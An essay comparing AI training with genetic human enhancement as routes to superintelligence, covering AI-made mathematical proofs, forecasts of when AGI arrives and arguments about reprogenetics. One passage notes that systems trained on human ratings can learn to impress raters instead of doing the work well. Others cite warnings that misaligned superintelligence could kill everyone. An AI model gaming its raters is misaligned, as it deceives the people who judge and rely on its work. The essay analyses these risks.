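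Researchers can sometimes work out what a network has learned. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers as a clock does, starting again from 0 after 112. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry, a method nobody had programmed into it. Decoding this took skilled work, even though a child can do the task. Nobody has a comparable account of what a large model does when it proves a new theorem.

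### Evolution, breeding and training

Natural selection is a precedent, since it produced human minds without understanding anything. It didn't write out their procedures either. The human genome holds about 800 megabytes, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording even one bit about each connection would take some 16,000 times as much space as the genome has. Unless the wiring is extremely repetitive, genes must mostly specify a brain that can learn, and the brain learns the rest from experience. Similarly, AI developers specify a system that can learn, and the system learns the rest in training.

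The genetic route also works from outcomes, but the three processes get very different feedback.

| | Natural selection | Selecting or editing embryos | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | DNA, including new mutations | Variants people already carry | Weights |
| What counts as success | Surviving descendants | A higher predicted test score | A lower penalty on the training task |
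| Feedback | Whether a whole organism reproduces | An estimated effect for each variant | A slope for each weight |
| When the feedback comes | Every generation | Usually once, from people with ordinary genomes | After every small step |

A polygenic score resembles a list of slopes. An editor who makes 500 changes at once takes one long step along slopes measured at the starting point. In the one-weight example, a step 20 times as long would move *w* from 2 to 5.6 and the output to 16.8, which is further from 9 than before. Training avoids this by taking short steps and measuring the slopes again after each one. Developers can also discard a failed network, while a failed edit could harm a child.

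People who train AI systems can also change the architecture, so the premise that selection explores only one design doesn't apply to them. This makes training much more like natural selection than like breeding falcons.

Evolution produced minds without a theory of how they work, but it took billions of years and a whole planet, so it doesn't show that engineers could build a mind without such a theory in a reasonable time.

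### What the designers had to understand

Developers did have to understand a good deal about learning. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, calculates the slopes for all the weights together. Without it, someone training a network with 100 billion weights would have to nudge each one separately, rerunning the network 100 billion times to take a single step. The transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a network relate each word to all the earlier ones and makes good use of chips that do many calculations at once.

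AI developers also learned from measurements that nobody could fully explain, as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models fell smoothly as the models got bigger and trained on more text. Using ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11 per cent.

The AI researcher Rich Sutton had described the pattern in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). For decades, he wrote, researchers had tried to build their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing eventually worked better each time. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only methods that could discover them. His examples were games and perception, so in 2019 a critic could fairly say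 that none of them involved a new idea about the world.

The critic could also say that language models get their creativity from the people who wrote their training text. That text contains millions of proofs, arguments and stories, so the developers may have copied the products of human thinking much as geneticists copy nature's design. This is probably a large part of why the method works, but it doesn't support the claim that builders need a theory, since copying is one way to do without one. Some systems also need no human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. However, the rules of a game include a perfect test of who has won, and most creative work has no such test.

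### From finding papers to writing proofs

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the person who maintains a list of Erdős's problems didn't know about.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Most of these problems have answers that their writers already know, so the score measures skill more than discovery. Astra also solved some open problems in Epoch's separate Erdős collection, but a run with a fixed budget solved only 2 of 68.

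AI systems had already begun to make real discoveries by then. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company released ten more results, on problems where it said the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each result cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

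In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is meant to prove that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The company's AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another system took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

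The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began its run only after news of their work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies using their data or ideas. A dispute about creativity depends on where the ideas came from, and a computer check of the proof can show only whether it is correct.

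### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Its model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, or about eleven for each group published. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

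The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it. It revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

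Correct proofs can still be useless to readers. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Deutsch cares about explanations, and even a correct proof explains little to an expert who can't follow it.

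One of the October results has fared better. The Riemann zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly prime numbers occur. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a separate proof of a weaker limit, 11/12.

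There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the standard estimate of that number could be wrong by about 10^21 if the limit is 7/8, but only by about 10^12 if it is 1/2, as Riemann conjectured.

Even this weaker "quasi-Riemann" result impressed mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the argument and that one of them called its implications "staggering". The proof drew on techniques by Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and his collaborator Maksym Radziwiłł. In late October Dunn thought the 11/12 proof was correct, but kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* quotes his warning that it was "too early to say" whether it would help settle the full hypothesis.

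### A proof that nobody can read

Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

The small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows from the previous ones, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several other proof checkers accepted the proof itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require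 publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The main evidence about who had the ideas is Alpöge's own account, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he proposed combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

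He gives one example. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simple proof of a related theorem about counting the points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at every point, there can be no more than ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge says that ideas from the simpler setting led the two of them to try imitating the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expects will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

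If his account is right, Claude produced at least one idea that he hadn't given it. However, he works for the company that makes Claude. The proof also builds on recent work from elsewhere, since his timeline starts with a technique that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The result shows what a very good mathematician and an AI system can do together, but not what either could have done alone.

Mathematicians had said in advance that solving this problem would take new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), saying in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. About five weeks before the announcement, he suggested that a proof might come in 2050 and would need something beyond current AI. Tests of creativity rarely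 have their difficulty stated so clearly beforehand.

But Tao may have been wrong about what the problem needed. The proof could be an enormous combination of known tools that no person had the patience to assemble. Nobody can tell until people understand it, and Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before having mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Although its theorem is much weaker, the quasi-Riemann proof is for now better evidence that a trained system can produce an explanation, because people have followed it.

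### Research without a proof checker

AI systems have done worse on tasks where no program can judge the result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with another company's model turned out much the same.

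Two cases are very few, and stronger systems have come out since July. Still, we would expect this pattern if training works best with a clear test. A program can check whether code runs, but it takes judgement to tell whether an experiment answers an interesting question, and the agents' judgement apparently wasn't good enough.

A biological result from September is harder to assess. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, at least some of the insight came from people. Biologists can test what the enzymes do, but as with Navier–Stokes, the result is poor evidence of machine creativity while people disagree about what the machine started with.

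### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder reports that Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He doesn't think we can test for general intelligence the way we test software. He says we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", which includes how they chose what to work on.

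The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard, because Alpöge chose the problem and the public account of how they solved it is his. The October manuscripts may come closer. Some of their questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, a trained system can find worthwhile problems as well as solve them, though Deutsch could answer that producing questions on request is different from caring about one.

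Deutsch's standard also seems too demanding as a test of creativity. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was creative even though Fermat had posed the problem. Deutsch would presumably reply that Wiles chose to spend years on it and chose many smaller problems along the way. That is true, but then the interesting choices are those made while working out a proof, and Alpöge says Claude made some choices of that kind.

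Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a different objection. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, a view the French magazine Alliancy reported again in September 2026. He has long argued that predicting words teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves, or how to plan by imagining the consequences of an action. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A proof about prime numbers hardly bears on this objection, but a language model that could take control of an unfamiliar robot and learn to clear up a kitchen in an afternoon would be strong evidence against it.

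Even if LeCun's objection to language models is right, it does little to support Deutsch's view that building a mind requires a theory of creativity. LeCun proposes a network that learns, largely from video, to predict what will happen in the world. He wants a different architecture and objective, but he still expects training to find the procedures.

Jeremy Budd, a mathematician, and Tim Scarfe, who hosts a podcast on machine learning, come closer to Deutsch's concern in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026). They argue that creative people can set their own constraints because they have a sense of taste that tells them which ideas are worth pursuing. AI systems need someone else to supply the constraints, and the understanding in those constraints "comes from outside the system". In mathematics, people wrote Lean, chose the definitions in its library and stated most of the famous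 problems, and the machine only searches within what they set up.

They published this in January 2026, and part of it is already out of date. They wrote that systems can often recognise good solutions but generate mediocre ones. In mathematics, people now often complain of the reverse, that systems produce correct proofs faster than anyone can read them. The point about frames has held up better. It would be wrong if a system introduced a concept that nobody had asked for and mathematicians then used it on other problems. The chain of theta lifts may turn out to be such a concept, but by Alpöge's account it came out of his joint work with Claude, and Claude's own suggestion was how long the chain should be.

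Human mathematicians also work inside inherited frames. Euclid's successors used his axioms for two thousand years, and much of what they proved was creative. Few people ever invent a new frame, so if creativity required it, most people would not count as creative.

Budd and Scarfe also note that nobody calls a jet's flight pseudo-flight, even though a jet flies by very different means from an albatross. They accept that a machine could be creative by unfamiliar means, but object that small changes to an input fool existing systems, that the systems' skills don't transfer, and that their output is derivative. Anyone can test these claims, which makes this objection more useful than one that no result could count against.

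### Tasks with a test and tasks without one

Engineers evidently don't need to understand creativity before they build a system that helps solve famous problems in mathematics. Someone could defend the claim that they do by saying that these solutions weren't creative, but then creativity matters less than people thought, because a machine without it can contribute to work that leading mathematicians expected to require new ideas.

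Mathematics is special because Lean can accept a proof that nobody specified in advance. Translating proofs into Lean is also getting faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI systems. That seems plausible for programs, chips and perhaps many drugs. It is less clear for a theory of dark matter, since a silly hypothesis can fit all the data, and even less clear for a new kind of art or for a constitution whose faults may take a century to appear.

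Where there is no formal test, developers can use people's ratings, as they have long done to train language models. Raters can prefer one answer without being able to say why, so this method doesn't require a theory of good writing. But raters can only reward what they recognise as good, and a system can learn to impress them instead of doing the work well. The problem is worst for ideas that go beyond the best human judges, and a superintelligence would have to work with such ideas in most domains. Training on mathematics might also improve a system's judgement elsewhere, or the system might learn to prove the hardest theorems and still be unable to do everyday tasks such as planning a wedding.

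This doesn't show that a theory of creativity is what's missing, because a better way of judging results or a wider range of training tasks might be enough. Natural selection produced physicists without testing a theory of physics. So Deutsch's claim remains possible but unproven for work that no machine can check. The two rejected projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study are slight evidence for it. We would learn more by repeating that experiment with the systems of late 2026, many more questions, and judges who don't know which results came from a machine than by proving another theorem.

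## Could the genetic route lead to the understanding, and would it be in time?

If a superior mind requires a theory of thought, some people expect genetically enhanced people to find it. The genetic route would then be the first stage of a plan, in which geneticists help produce a generation more able than any before it. In the second stage, that generation would work out the algorithms of thought that nobody alive today can. The enhanced people wouldn't have to be superintelligent themselves, so it would matter less if the gains from existing genetic variants ended well short of superintelligence.

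### Enhanced people as discoverers

Hsu combined the two routes in about 2015, in the Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He described AI as a search through an endless space of possible programs. Evolution had searched that space by brute force over billions of years, and he thought people had little idea how to find the few programs that think. A researcher might stumble on a design she couldn't understand, but Hsu found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding.

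Hsu therefore expected progress to depend on exceptional minds, as computing had depended on Alan Turing and von Neumann. Better minds would invent better machine learning, geneticists would use it to improve human DNA, and the next generation would be even more capable. He called enhanced humans "the driver of change over the next 100 years, but perhaps eventually surpassed", and thought the process would probably begin by 2050.

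So far, AI developers have made a decade of systematic progress without genetically enhanced people and with little of the comprehension that Hsu thought they would need. Genetics has been slower. Hsu expected that within about ten years researchers would have about a million genomes, and that their algorithms would then suddenly become much better at predicting traits from DNA. In 2025 GeneSmith was still calculating what a million genomes paired with IQ scores would make possible.

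Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want enhanced researchers for a different reason. They expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies produce it by training, because nobody would know how to give it the goals its makers intend, which AI researchers call the alignment problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that enhanced people would only need to be able to design a superintelligence from knowledge of how it works, instead of training a system that nobody understands. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also in the supplement, says that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might develop a good enough theory of intelligence to succeed on the first try.

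Yudkowsky and Soares hope for better judgement as well as more ideas. Alchemists often believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and had no way to tell that they weren't. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Slightly smarter people might notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually expect an idea to work only when it would.

This is the least supported part of the plan. Isaac Newton was surely one of the most able people who ever lived, yet he spent decades on alchemy. The study of gifted children that Hsu cites links higher scores to patents and doctorates, but that isn't much evidence about whether very able people know when they are wrong.

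### One person in 780 billion

On a bell curve, only about one person in 780 billion reaches Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs above the average. The chance that such a person is alive today is about 1 per cent. At 130 million births a year, one would be born about every 6,000 years on average. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets the target so high because he thinks that handling AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that today's population couldn't solve in the decades available.

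A programme could produce such people without raising its average to +7 SDs. Suppose that it adds 50 IQ points, the gain that both GeneSmith and Benson-Tilsen have calculated for their preferred methods, and that the children otherwise vary as much as other people do. Their average would be 3.3 SDs above normal. About one in 8,000 would be at least 3.7 SDs above that average, so 100,000 children would include about 12 people at or above +7 SDs. They would also include nearly 4,800 people above +5 SDs, about twice as many as expected in the whole world today.

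Large numbers would also help with qualities that geneticists can't easily select for. In a 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics (his term for choosing or changing the genomes of future children), Benson-Tilsen writes that wisdom, curiosity and persistence are probably harder to increase than intelligence. Some of the enhanced people would need to have these qualities by chance. If one in ten did, probably only one or two of the 12 people at +7 SDs would be suited to the work.

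### How long it would take

In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates that the genetic route would take 40 to 50 years. He thinks it will take 15 to 30 years before anyone can use the technology on a large scale, including artificial wombs, laboratory-made eggs and reliable editing. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, since most historical geniuses made their first major contributions in their twenties, and after that they would have to do the research.

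His upper figure is too low, because 30 years of development and 20 of childhood add up to 50, leaving no time for research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades. The table allows 5 to 20 years for this. Its slow case also assumes that an enhanced child would take 25 years to become an active researcher, the high end of a commenter's estimate of 20 to 25 years on Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* (2026).

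| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the technique safe and widely available | 15 years | 30 years |
| Raising and training the first generation | 20 years | 25 years |
| Research by that generation | 5 years | 20 years |
| Total | 40 years | 75 years |
| Completion, counting from 2026 | 2066 | 2101 |
| Each further generation | 25 years | 45 years |

A small programme could start sooner because it wouldn't need artificial wombs. If a few hundred enhanced children were born in 2036, the first of them could begin research in about 2056. But a cautious government might want to see those children reach adulthood before it allowed thousands more, which would delay the larger programme by another 20 years.

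More money could increase the number of enhanced children but could hardly shorten the time they need to grow up and be educated. Millidge guesses that each enhanced person would cost about $100,000 to produce, so a trillion dollars, which he compares to the scale of spending on data centres, would pay for ten million of them.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI could do this research range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is near the early end. *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?* (Chinen, 2026) reports that he expected AGI in about two years, with a range of one to four, and that there would then be as many AI geniuses as a country has people. The forecast dates from early 2026, so its range runs from 2027 to 2030.

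His colleague Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May. OpenAI said in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. All three forecasts come from companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, though these companies also see their unreleased systems before anyone else.

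In July, forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the computing power behind AI, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. LeCun gives no date but thinks language models will never reach human level.

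The slowest dated forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. It defined AGI as a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

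Even those dates are earlier than 2066, but they are medians, and AGI could arrive well after them. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, another 40 per cent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 per cent for later or never. If the middle 40 per cent is spread evenly over those 50 years, the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2066 is about 47 per cent. If the genetic work went as fast as Millidge thinks possible, enhanced people would therefore have nearly an even chance of finishing first on the slowest forecasts, but almost no chance on Amodei's or Clark's.

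The faster forecasts currently look more credible. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it surveyed the experts in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. But these forecasts are about different things, and an automated AI researcher might fall well short of superintelligence.

### A biological intelligence explosion

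The genetic route would be much more competitive if each generation could quickly produce a better one. *The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum post, describes a human version of the intelligence explosion that Good predicted for machines. In this scenario, geneticists improve their own intelligence, which makes them better at genetics, so they find and use further improvements.

In the post's version of the explosion, the geneticists edit their own adult brains instead of waiting for children. The post suggests that within a couple of decades doctors might safely change dozens or hundreds of genes in an adult. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would achieve much. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, the best periods for learning have passed, and many brain cells would not receive the edits. His optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three SDs.

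He also doubts that adult methods would be quick to develop. A researcher might have to wait a year to see whether one treatment had worked in one volunteer, and even then might not know how much of the improvement came from practice on the tests. For embryos, billions of living people already provide evidence about which genomes go with high ability.

Without adult editing, each round of improvement has to wait for children to grow up. At the table's fastest pace of 25 years per generation, 20 rounds would take 500 years. If an AI developer needed three months per round, 20 rounds would take five years. Ordinary scientists would keep refining the methods between human generations, so children born in 2050 would benefit from whatever was known by then. But the process could become explosive only if enhanced people contributed to it, and they couldn't do so until at least 20 years after the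 improvement that produced them.

No one can copy a successful human mind or run it faster. If an AI system becomes an excellent researcher, its developer can run 1,000 copies at once, given enough chips. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, together they do 10,000 years of work in a year. An enhanced mathematician does one year of work in a year, though it may be extraordinary work. A clone of her would have to grow up first and might not become a mathematician.

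Each round also needs a new source of improvement. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, notes that the gene pool has a limited number of helpful variants and that brain volume is hard to increase. Experiments on people would also be expensive, and many would be immoral or illegal. The first rounds would use up the variants with the largest known effects, so later rounds would depend on ever smaller effects or entirely new DNA.

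*The biological intelligence explosion* accepts that brain size and neurons set limits but argues that they are far away, because food is now cheap enough to feed a brain that uses ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that blood supply is also a problem, since such a brain would need about ten times as much blood, which is twice what the heart normally pumps to the whole body. The author agreed that blood supply, waste and heat might prevent this.

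So a biological explosion is unlikely, but a single large jump could still matter a great deal. Millidge thinks millions of people as able as the greatest geniuses in history would change the world almost as much as AI would. Another commenter on *The biological intelligence explosion* expects the biological process to end early because at some point a moderately enhanced person would decide it was easier to write an AI from scratch than to push biology further.

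That is essentially the two-stage plan, and it matters only if understanding thought is neither too easy nor too hard. Millidge points out that anyone who fully understood the brain's algorithms could run them on a computer and have AGI directly. If ordinary researchers or trained AI systems find the algorithms within 40 years, enhanced people will be too late to discover them. The plan also fails if the algorithms are too hard even for people at +7 SDs to understand.

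### Benson-Tilsen's answer to short timelines

Benson-Tilsen accepts the basic objection, writing in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that it will. He argues that today's AI systems get most of their abilities by copying what people have written, need far more examples than people do to learn something, and are worse than people at producing good new concepts. AI speeds up programming, but he doesn't think programming is what limits the most important research.

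If OpenAI's models supplied the ideas behind its 2026 mathematical results, those results weaken his point about new concepts. His point about learning from few examples has held up better. Developers have overcome that weakness in mathematics by giving their systems enormous amounts of practice, but they can't do that for every kind of problem.

He then argues that speeding up reprogenetics is worthwhile even for someone who expects AGI fairly soon. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9 per cent after 40 years (0.95^40) and 7.7 per cent after 50. If enhanced people could make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, they would prevent a catastrophe in the 5.2 per cent of cases in which AGI arrives between those years. The *FAQ* gives the figures for annual chances of 5 and 10 per cent,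 and the table adds two more.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | Chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0% |
| 30% | 2 years | 0.00006% |

Clark's forecast corresponds to a yearly chance of about 30 per cent, and at that rate the benefit disappears. But nobody should be certain of such a rate. Someone might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that AGI is much harder than it looks and the rate is only 2 per cent. The benefit is then about 0.8 percentage points, almost all of it from the possibility that AGI is hard. This is the best part of Benson-Tilsen's answer, because it works even for people who disagree with him about what is likely.

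The calculation is generous in other ways, though, because it assumes that AGI would certainly be catastrophic without enhanced people and that they would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and enhanced people would have a 20% chance of preventing it, the 5.2 percentage points shrink to about half a point. The ten-year acceleration is also an assumption, since nobody knows how much faster the biology would advance with extra funding.

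The commenter on *New cause area* found the answer only partly convincing and thought working directly on alignment was more practical. An aligned AI could then help develop human enhancement faster and more safely. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is too hard for today's researchers to solve quickly, which is why he wants smarter ones. But he admits in the same post that he isn't sure intelligence amplification would reduce the risk from AI. Smarter people could also build a dangerous AI sooner.

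Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that governments would first have to stop the race to superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen also considers a pause a top priority, and sees enhancing people as one purpose for it. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, for a few weeks or until they had better safeguards, but a pause for this purpose would have to last about 40 years.

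### Would enhanced people share our values?

Millidge mainly objects that a population of enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. People are often selfish, they can scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can copy an AI, monitor some of its reasoning, return it to an earlier version and retrain it, but nobody can do any of this to a person. Each enhanced person would also be different, so aligning one wouldn't ensure that the others were aligned.

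*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that similar beings tend to have similar values. Enhanced people would have human brains and grow up in human families, and a slow process would give everyone else time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that modestly enhanced people would keep the same basic emotions and motives, though they think it reasonable to worry that some might try to seize power. The reply is convincing for people slightly more capable than von Neumann, who would differ from the rest of us about as much as he did, but much less convincing for someone 30 standard deviations above the mean, whose genome would be unlike any that has ever produced a person.
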